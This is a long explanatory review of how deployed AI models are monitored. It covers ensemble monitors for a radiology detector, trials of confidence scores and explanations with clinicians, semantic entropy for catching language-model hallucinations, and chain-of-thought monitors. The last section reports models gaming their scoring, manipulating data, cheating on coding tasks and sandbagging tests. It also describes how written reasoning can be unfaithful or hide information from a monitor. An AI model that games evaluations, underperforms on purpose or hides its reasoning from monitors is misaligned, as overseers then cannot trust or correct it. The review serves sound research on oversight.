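Many hospitals buy commercial models, which may output only a yes or a no, with no confidence score and no access to their internals. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor for one such product at Stanford University. The product detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it for sale.

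Fang and colleagues' *Ensembled Monitoring Model* consists of five neural networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 public scans to do the same task as the detector. Each network gives its own yes or no for a new scan, and the monitor counts how many of the five agree with the detector. The monitor requires labels only for training.

They tested it on 2,919 scans from their own hospital, of which 1,315 showed a haemorrhage.

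| Agreement with the detector | Detector right | Detector wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| Four or fewer | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Agreement therefore separates safer results from riskier ones. If a hospital flagged every scan without full agreement, it would catch 77% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 36%. The other 23% are the 138 scans on which all five networks made the same mistake as the detector, so no agreement threshold can catch them. Most of these scans showed a very faint haemorrhage or something that closely resembled one, such as a calcification. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong result could give doctors false confidence.

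The detector missed 532 haemorrhages and raised 60 false alarms. Even when all five networks agreed that a scan showed no haemorrhage, 12% of those scans had one. That share is high partly because haemorrhages were common in the test set, appearing in 45% of scans. If they appeared in only 5% and the networks performed equally well, the share would be about 1%.

Fang and colleagues also used attributions to explain the agreement between networks. On 281 scans that radiologists had annotated in detail, they trained a second model to predict when all five networks would agree, and computed its Shapley values. For scans with a haemorrhage, the volume of blood mattered most, and larger haemorrhages produced more agreement. An operator could use this to warn staff about small haemorrhages, but Fang and colleagues didn't test whether this would help.

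### What the flags would catch

For practical use, Fang and colleagues chose much stricter thresholds than "any disagreement". They flagged a positive result when at most two of the five networks agreed with it, and a negative result only when none of the five agreed with it. They resampled the scans to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a haemorrhage, because 45% is unusually high and the average at their own hospital was about 17%.

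They reported the relative gain in the detector's accuracy if radiologists corrected every flagged error, alongside the rate of false alarms. The gain is calculated separately for positive and negative results. The false-alarm figures fit all three settings only if they are shares of *all* scans, which differs from the false-alarm rate used so far. The last three columns of this table assume this reading and are calculated per 1,000 scans from the published percentages and the counts of right and wrong results.

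| Scans with a haemorrhage | Detector's result | Gain in accuracy | False alarms | Wrong results | Wrong results flagged | Right results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | positive | 4.7% | 0.89% | 26 | 8 | 9 |
| 15% | positive | 11% | 0.45% | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | positive | 38% | 0.14% | 36 | 11 | 1 |
| 30% | negative | 3.4% | 1.1% | 121 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | negative | 1.4% | 1.3% | 61 | 11 | 13 |
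| 5% | negative | 0.41% | 1.4% | 20 | 4 | 14 |

The 38% gain looks impressive mainly because the starting point is low. When 5% of patients have a haemorrhage, the detector produces 36 false positives and 30 true positives, so only 46% of its positive results are correct. Correcting 11 of the false positives raises this to 63%. The monitor flags about a third of the false positives and a fifth of the missed haemorrhages in every setting, so it performs no better here than elsewhere.

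Fang and colleagues conclude that flags on negative results bring a net benefit only in the 30% setting, because in the other settings the false alarms outweigh the gain. But comparing the two percentages gives a missed haemorrhage the same weight as an unnecessary second look. In the 5% setting, radiologists would review 18 flagged negative results and find 4 haemorrhages the detector had missed. Many hospitals would probably accept the extra reviews, because a haemorrhage can kill within days.

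The gains also depend on radiologists correcting every flagged error. They are measured against the detector alone, but in practice a radiologist reads the scan anyway and might notice the error without a flag. The benefit to patients could therefore be much smaller than the gains in the table. The thresholds may also inflate the results somewhat, because Fang and colleagues apparently chose them using the detector's accuracy on the same scans.

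Another doubt is that the detector found only 60% of the haemorrhages. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a review that combined 51 studies, reports an average of 94.5% for such systems. The Stanford scans may have been unusually difficult, or this product may be weak. If the five networks are better at the task, the hospital would gain more by replacing the detector with them than by monitoring it. A stronger detector would make fewer errors, and a larger share of those would probably be on scans that the monitor also gets wrong.

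The peer-reviewed version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025. *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* (Carey) gives that version's largest gain as 38.57%, in line with the preprint. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training scans didn't represent all groups well. It recommends the monitor for spotting a decline in performance as well as single errors. The 2025 preprint proposes tracking agreement over time to detect such a decline but doesn't test this.

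Some detectors do supply their own confidence, which takes less computation than running five extra networks. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, studied one such detector on 2,960 head scans from a hospital in Würzburg. The detector found 294 of 314 haemorrhages. Its confidence ranges from 50% to 100%, and they tried counting every scan below a certain confidence as positive, so that a person would check it. A threshold of 60% significantly improved the AUC for finding haemorrhages (p = 0.018). But they tried ten thresholds and chose the best, which makes the result less convincing than a p-value of 0.018 would normally be.

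The Würzburg study also has a weakness in its labels. A second radiologist checked a scan only when the detector and the original report disagreed. If both had missed a haemorrhage, the study counted the scan as a correct negative. It therefore left out errors that the detector shares with people, which are the hardest to catch.

### Monitors in live use

Prospective studies, which follow a monitor while a hospital or company is using it, are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. In one of the closest, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) installed a monitoring system at two trusts of the UK's National Health Service and connected it to two commercial products that read chest X-rays. This was still a simulation, because the X-rays were old ones.

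The system compares each image with the others, tracks how often each product reports each finding, and records how often readers accept the product's output. It flagged 78 of 898 images at one trust as unusual, and Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had a quality problem, such as poor positioning. The number flagged is not very informative, because the threshold was slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores and would flag nearly a tenth of almost any collection. Luis and colleagues don't report how many of the unflagged images had similar problems.

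To track the findings, the system predicts from a patient's age and sex how likely the product is to report, say, a mediastinal mass. It then adds up the evidence, image by image, that the odds of a report have doubled or halved. This raised four alarms, three for one product and one for the other. Luis and colleagues had no correct answers to check the alarms against, and they acknowledge that some may be due to chance. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so monitoring twenty findings in two directions, for instance, would produce about two alarms by chance alone.

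The readers' behaviour also changed at one of the trusts, where their estimated rate of accepting the product's output rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. The study had no correct answers to check the output against, so the readers may have learned to trust a good tool or may have stopped checking it.

The system kept its raw data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted the second trust's data later than that, so they lost the records of its images and the products' outputs, and could report those results for only one trust. A hospital that investigated an alarm two months late would be missing the same records.

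Luis and colleagues cite reports from the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs, which all monitor models in routine care. The Mayo Clinic's programme, for example, combines automatic alerts and dashboards with daily, weekly and annual checks on use, failures, changes in the data and feedback from staff. Luis and colleagues don't mention any measured effect of this monitoring on errors or patients. They also cite *LungIMPACT*, a randomised trial that covered more than 90,000 chest X-rays, so prospective studies of this size are possible. That trial tested whether AI could speed up care by putting urgent X-rays first, and didn't evaluate a monitor.

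Deployed models do get worse, so a live study would have declines to detect. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses across the country. The model's performance changed little between 2016 and 2019, and the study analyses the start of the pandemic separately as a period of sudden change. According to *From model failure to system harm*, the share of the model's positive predictions that were right fell over time, and its false positives increased. The Veterans Health Administration study recommends sending users real-time alerts when a change in performance is likely to do harm, but an analysis of past predictions can't show how users would respond to them.

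Radiologists may not always respond to the flags. *From model failure to system harm* reports that staff accept fewer alerts as the number of notifications grows, and that doctors performing colonoscopies respond less to repeated computer prompts over a series of procedures. At the thresholds Fang and colleagues chose, their monitor would flag between 3% and 5% of scans. Radiologists might handle that easily, or they might start to ignore the flags after a month in which most were false. We can't tell from the 2,919 scans, because no radiologist was deciding what to do about a flag.

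The operating-room study has the same gap. If the monitor had been running when the anaesthesia field went blank, someone would still have had to notice one curve among 2,185, trace it to the record system and get the link repaired before the fault ended on its own. Old records can't show whether staff would have done this. A live study could test this by running the monitor at several hospitals, showing the alarms to staff at some and only logging them at the rest, and comparing how long the faults lasted.

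## Trials with people: whether users catch more errors

In the last step of many monitoring plans, the software shows a confidence score or an explanation beside a prediction, and a person such as a doctor or loan officer decides whether to trust it. Fang and colleagues didn't test their radiology monitor with people reading the images, but other researchers have run randomised experiments on this step. Most of these experiments give people a model's advice with or without the extra information and compare the resulting decisions.

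### Accuracy, rejection and trust

These experiments measure how often people's final decisions are right, how often people reject the model's wrong predictions, and how much they say they trust the model. Only the rate at which people reject wrong predictions directly measures whether they catch errors, and it can fall while the overall accuracy of their decisions stays the same.

Suppose the lender's model is right about 80 of 100 applications. A loan officer accepts 90% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. When she rejects a prediction, she chooses the opposite answer, so she is right about 72 + 8 = 80 applications. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right predictions and 80% of the wrong ones, so she is right about 76 + 4 = 80. Her accuracy is the same, but she catches 4 of the model's errors instead of 8.

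If explanations raise the acceptance of right predictions by *a* and of wrong predictions by *b*, and the model's accuracy is *p*, then

$$\text{change in the officer's accuracy} = p\,a - (1-p)\,b$$

When the model is accurate, *b* has little weight, so an explanation that only makes people more likely to follow the model can raise their accuracy. If the model's accuracy falls to 60%, the same officer gets 70 applications right without explanations and 65 with them. A trial that uses an accurate model can therefore favour explanations that would make a later decline in the model's accuracy more harmful.

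### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. For each of 40 people, the workers saw eight facts and made a prediction, then chose between their own and the model's. Half also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

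Workers who saw the model's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas workers who saw no scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level. But the scores didn't improve the workers' final accuracy. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model even where its confidence was lowest. When they rejected a doubtful prediction, they usually had nothing better to replace it with. A loan officer who distrusts a prediction needs another source of information, such as a call to the applicant's employer.

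In a later experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, using reviews chosen so that a model was 84% accurate. People working alone were 82% accurate. Those who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were 89% accurate, better than either people or the model alone. No group saw recommendations without confidence, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from showing the model's confidence.

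Both experiments made confidence scores unusually easy to use. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, whereas the lender's staff would wait a year. The researchers also made sure the scores were calibrated. After a shift in the data, the scores could be far too high, and neither experiment tested how people respond to that.

### Explanations and the acceptance of wrong advice

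Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations, using a bar chart of each feature's Shapley value. The chart didn't make people more selective or more accurate. Only nine people saw it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,626 people and about 100 in each condition. Besides the beer reviews, it used book reviews and logic questions from the US law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people who saw explanations scored 88%, compared with 89% for those who saw only the recommendation and its confidence (p = 0.24). The other two tasks showed no significant difference either.

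On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference that the averages obscured. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise those errors unaided and so learned to rely on the model less. The results for wrong advice depend on few examples, because each set of 50 reviews contained only eight wrong recommendations.

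Two attempts at better explanations also failed to raise accuracy significantly. One added arguments for the second most likely answer when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with these recommendations less often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves. The other used explanations written by an expert.

Earlier experiments seemed more favourable to explanations because the models in them were more accurate than the people. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the model 87%, and people who saw the model's advice with explanations 75%. Anything that persuades people to follow a more accurate model will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them recognise the model's errors.

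Two medical experiments also found no sign that explanations help users catch more errors. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), participants agreed with 77% of the model's wrong predictions when they saw no explanation and 92% when they saw the importance of each feature (p = 0.02). Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 58% without explanations and 60% with them, while the model alone scored 80%. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), advice without explanations raised doctors' accuracy from 66% to 72%, and adding explanations produced no further significant gain. Agreement with wrong advice rose from 63% to 68%, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably.

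### Transparent models and strange apartments

Some developers avoid separate explanations by using a model simple enough for people to read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

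To test whether people would notice a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistics) in the first experiment and about 0.3 in a repeat with prices scaled to the US average.

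The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every apartment's price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved people's estimates about a third of a standard deviation further from the model's inflated prices, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

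This result is encouraging for monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs, because a plain warning helped people where a full view of the model had not. But the researchers wrote the warnings themselves and attached them only to apartments they knew the model would overprice. A real monitor would also flag many apartments the model priced correctly.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The trial most like a monitoring failure used models with deliberate faults. Jabbour and co-authors (*JAMA*, 2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, viewed their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician was assigned two cases without a model, three with a standard model and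 three with a biased one. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

Half the clinicians saw heatmaps along with the model's predictions. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0% without a model.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

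The biased models made clinicians much less accurate than they were without a model. The heatmaps reduced this loss of accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made the loss slightly worse or prevented more than half of it.

Adebayo and colleagues had found that attribution maps often fail to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects, but in this trial the maps did reveal the faults. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. The clinicians still did badly with this evidence in front of them. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

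### Trials and meta-analyses from 2025 and 2026

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent trial. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. A control group worked alone. The other three groups saw advice from GPT-4, given as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

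Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists accepted the model's first diagnosis suggest a different cause. The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

| Form of advice | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
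| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better because they accepted more of the correct ones. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it didn't (75%). The advantage of reasoning over a bare diagnosis remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong. Radiologists were clearly worst at catching errors when they saw the list of five, though each radiologist saw only four to seven wrong diagnoses.

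A smaller experiment found that explanations did not improve accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. They had been told the model was about 76% accurate, and would have done much better by always following it. The reported test statistics imply that the experiment had only about 27 participants.

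Reviews of the field have found little strong evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviews (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing a model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

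Such small differences are hard to detect. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which advice with explanations beat advice without them by as little as 0.07 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Most of these trials therefore can't rule out a small benefit, although one that small would matter little to a hospital unless it came mainly in cases where the model was wrong.

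The largest recent synthesis is somewhat more favourable. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, though this second figure comes from only 54 experiments. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found a similar pattern, with people and AI together doing 0.64 better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better of the two.

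In the new analysis, the gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI's advice came with an explanation (p = 0.002). But those experiments may also have used better models or easier tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. They also didn't analyse right and wrong advice separately, so the gain could come from people following good advice more often, as it seems to have among the radiologists. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about a lender's risk score.

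### Stated trust

People's opinions of a model are a poor guide to how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, people rated their confidence in the two-feature formula a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than others rated theirs in the hidden eight-feature one. But they followed its predictions no more closely, and the difference in ratings did not reappear in the second experiment. Among the people judging beer reviews, 70% found the model helpful when it gave expert explanations that adapted to its confidence, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The radiologists found all three forms of advice about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed.

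Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model. More detail didn't always improve the clinicians' trust or their diagnoses.

In the 2026 experiment with 27 participants, people became more confident in their own decisions even though explanations did not improve their accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that a model's advice made people slightly more confident and that explanations had no further effect. A hospital that wants to know whether a new heatmap helps its doctors catch more errors has to show them some wrong predictions, because a survey may reveal only whether they like the heatmap.

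### The case for explanations

Defenders of explanations reply that most trials have tested the wrong kind. Highlighted words show what influenced the model, but they rarely let a reader check the answer. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld, who found that explanations seldom help a person and a model do better together than either does alone, unless they help the person verify the answer. The written comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed fit this view. Only about 5% of the people who saw explanations mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning, while 9% used them to read faster.

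An explanation is also more useful if it looks wrong when the prediction is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested this in a clinical setting by varying whether the advice and its explanation were correct. Explanations improved performance when both were correct or both were wrong, but a correct explanation accompanying wrong advice misled people into agreeing with it. For the lender, an accurate statement that an applicant has heavy debts could make a wrong prediction of default more convincing. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* provides some evidence that explanations can help when the model is wrong. It reports that when readers of radiology reports and the model had both answered wrongly, the readers moved to the correct answer after seeing the model's explanation. The favourable result in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during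 telehealth strep throat screening* can't show whether explanations help people catch errors, because the participants saw only correct advice.

Other proposals change when and how people see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites work on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, and on deliberately incomplete explanations. The third apartment experiment suggests that it can help if people first make their own estimate. But this takes time, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy only when doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses. Having doctors judge first, which best protects their independence, may therefore also make good advice less useful.

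Training users is another possible remedy, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) argues for more research on it. In the melanoma study, doctors with the most experience examining skin lesions gained most from explanations, while less experienced doctors gained most from plain advice. This correlation doesn't show whether training would help, and the radiology trial found broadly similar effects across experience levels. A direct test would teach one group of clinicians what a biased model's heatmap looks like, then compare how many of the model's errors they reject with how many an untrained group rejects.

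The strongest reply is that explanations are more useful to developers than to people who act on single predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw the large weight on bathrooms in the model's formula and used it to invent apartments that the model would misprice. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which explanations revealed that an image classifier recognised huskies by the snow in the background. However, Bansal and colleagues cite a study in which explanations led data scientists to trust faulty models too much. Even so, a developer who suspects a fault can examine thousands of predictions, alter the inputs and wait for labels, whereas a clinician has to make an immediate decision about one patient.

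## Language models: disagreement between answers, and written reasoning

The uncertainty estimates described so far are for models that pick from a fixed list of answers or predict a number. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can express the same answer in many ways. For example, it may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Entropy calculated over wordings is then high, even though the model gives the same answer every time.

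Language models also offer a new kind of explanation. Many write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. An operator can have a second model check this text for signs of misbehaviour.

### Entropy over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by measuring disagreement between meanings. They wanted to detect *confabulations*, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that asking again may produce a different one. For example, when they asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Their method has three steps:

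1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges this.
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a customer asks the lender's chat assistant whether there is a fee for repaying a loan early. Of ten sampled answers, seven say there is no fee, two say the fee is 1%, and one says that a fee applies only in the first year. The semantic entropy is

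$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

If all ten answers are worded differently, the entropy over wordings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It is this high even if all ten mean the same thing, for example that there is no fee.

This version only counts answers, so it works with commercial models that return only text. Another version weights each group by the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. The two performed about equally well.

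The grouping step can separate answers that don't conflict. When asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, the model gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The method put these in different groups because the year doesn't imply the full date, so it counted a disagreement that hardly mattered. A question with several right answers, such as "Name a French river", would also produce high entropy even if every answer were correct.

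### The detection scores of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia articles, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. Some of the questions came with passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The table gives the average AUC for finding wrong answers across the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

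| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on labelled answers | 0.687 |

The trained classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training on labelled answers, which is an advantage when monitoring a model that will receive unfamiliar questions.

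Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy over these answers and the original claim. The average entropy across a claim's questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

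These scores come from models that are several generations old. The ranking of the methods may also have changed, since the model's own probability seemed to become a better guide as models grew larger.

### When every sample repeats the error

If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

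Suppose the lender introduced an early repayment fee last month, but the assistant learned the old rules. It answers all ten times that there is no fee, and would do the same in a thousand more samples. This is a concept shift with unchanged inputs, which no label-free monitor, including semantic entropy, can detect. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar acknowledged that semantic entropy won't catch consistent mistakes, and added that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is confident and systematically wrong.

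Ten samples can also agree by chance. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and a different one otherwise, all ten samples will give the more common answer in 35% of trials.

Some versions of semantic entropy can be zero even when the samples reveal an error. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the measure to single claims by sampling 25 other responses and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The score is the entropy over these three groups, so it is zero whether all 25 responses support the claim or all 25 contradict it. An operator using this version should therefore also check which group the responses fall into.

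*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for hospitals. Such a gate could stop a dose that the model made up on the spot, but it would let through an outdated dose that the model gives every time.

### Cheaper estimates

Semantic entropy requires ten answers where the user needs only one, and grouping them adds more work. The method compares each new answer in both directions with one member of every existing group, which takes 18 judgements if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

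Sampling fewer answers is one way to reduce computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that achieved the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, or about six instead of ten.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling during monitoring by using the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. The developer samples answers to a set of training questions, calculates their semantic entropy, and fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict it. The probe can then estimate the entropy for a new question from a single pass through the model.

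In tests, these probes worked better on new tasks than probes trained directly to predict whether an answer was right. With Llama-2-7B, they were still less accurate than methods that use ten times as much compute. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give a score of zero to an error that the model repeated in every answer. A probe trained on right and wrong answers could in principle learn to recognise some of these errors, but it needs labels.

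*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw scores that a model computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax discards some information, since adding 5 to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two questions can therefore both have zero semantic entropy but different raw scores. Ma and colleagues report that their measure detects errors significantly better than semantic entropy on several benchmarks. The measure could therefore catch some repeated errors, but only if the raw scores are lower for those errors than for correct answers.

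*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for methods that need little computation. Its method calculates the entropy of the model's choice at each token of a single answer, then combines the average and the highest value. It also converts these values to positions on a reference distribution, which makes scores comparable between models. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score did better than every other method that needs one pass and no access to activations. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample several answers.

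That doesn't prove the methods are equally good, because a comparison can miss a small difference. But an operator might accept a small loss in exchange for a score on every answer. The method requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Reasoning as an explanation

A model's chain of thought is easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but no mathematical rule links it to the computation that produced the answer.

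Written reasoning has one advantage over an attribution, though, because it can be part of the computation. When a model writes down an intermediate result, its later tokens can depend on that result. If the model can't do a task without writing, some of the necessary steps have to appear in the text.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models' written reasoning often openly describes their misbehaviour, such as exploiting a flaw in how developers score them or manipulating data to get a result. It is unclear how often the task requires models to write this down and how often they merely tend to. The difference matters for monitoring because a new model may lack that tendency.

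Reasoning that accurately reflects the computation is called *faithful*. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. To test for this, researchers add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
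- The model may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words themselves don't reflect it. Researchers test this by altering or removing parts of the reasoning and checking whether performance changes as expected.
- The wording may carry hidden information. Researchers test this by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether performance drops.

Reasoning can be easy to read and still fail all three tests, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility separately from faithfulness.

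### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

Researchers measure what the reasoning adds by giving a monitor different parts of the same record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors that all see the task. One also sees the reasoning, another sees the actions and final answers, and the third sees all of these. Each monitor is a language model that answers questions about what the tested model did, and the researchers check its answers against independent labels.

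Some tests check whether an added hint influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and check which steps the model took. A third set checks a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score is the detection rate multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of the honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging every run scores 0, and flagging half of them at random scores about 0.25.

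Monitors that were given the reasoning, with or without the actions, did substantially better than the monitor that was given only the actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. How much the reasoning helps depends on the misbehaviour. The action alone reveals that a model has deleted a database, but a model that deliberately does badly on a test may act the same as one that lacks the ability, and only the reasoning might show the difference.

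Scores from other studies aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score from the benchmark MonitorBench. Let p₁ be the share of right answers when the question includes a hint, and p₀ the share without it. At least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the right answers with the hint must be due to the hint, so

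$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of right answers that the monitor attributes to the hint}}{(p_1-p_0)/p_1},\ 1\right)$$

If a hint raises the share of right answers from 40% to 80%, at least 50% of the right answers given with the hint are due to it. A monitor that attributes 40% of them to the hint scores 0.8. However, a monitor that attributes every answer to the hint gets a perfect score, because the formula doesn't penalise false alarms. The score is also noisy for single questions, because Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times.

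A fair comparison also has to account for what a monitor could guess from the task alone. If models cheat on 90% of a certain kind of task, a monitor that always answers "cheated" is right 90% of the time, so one that reads the reasoning and is right 92% of the time gains only 2 percentage points. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) therefore defines the benefit of the reasoning relative to the best monitor that sees only the prompt.

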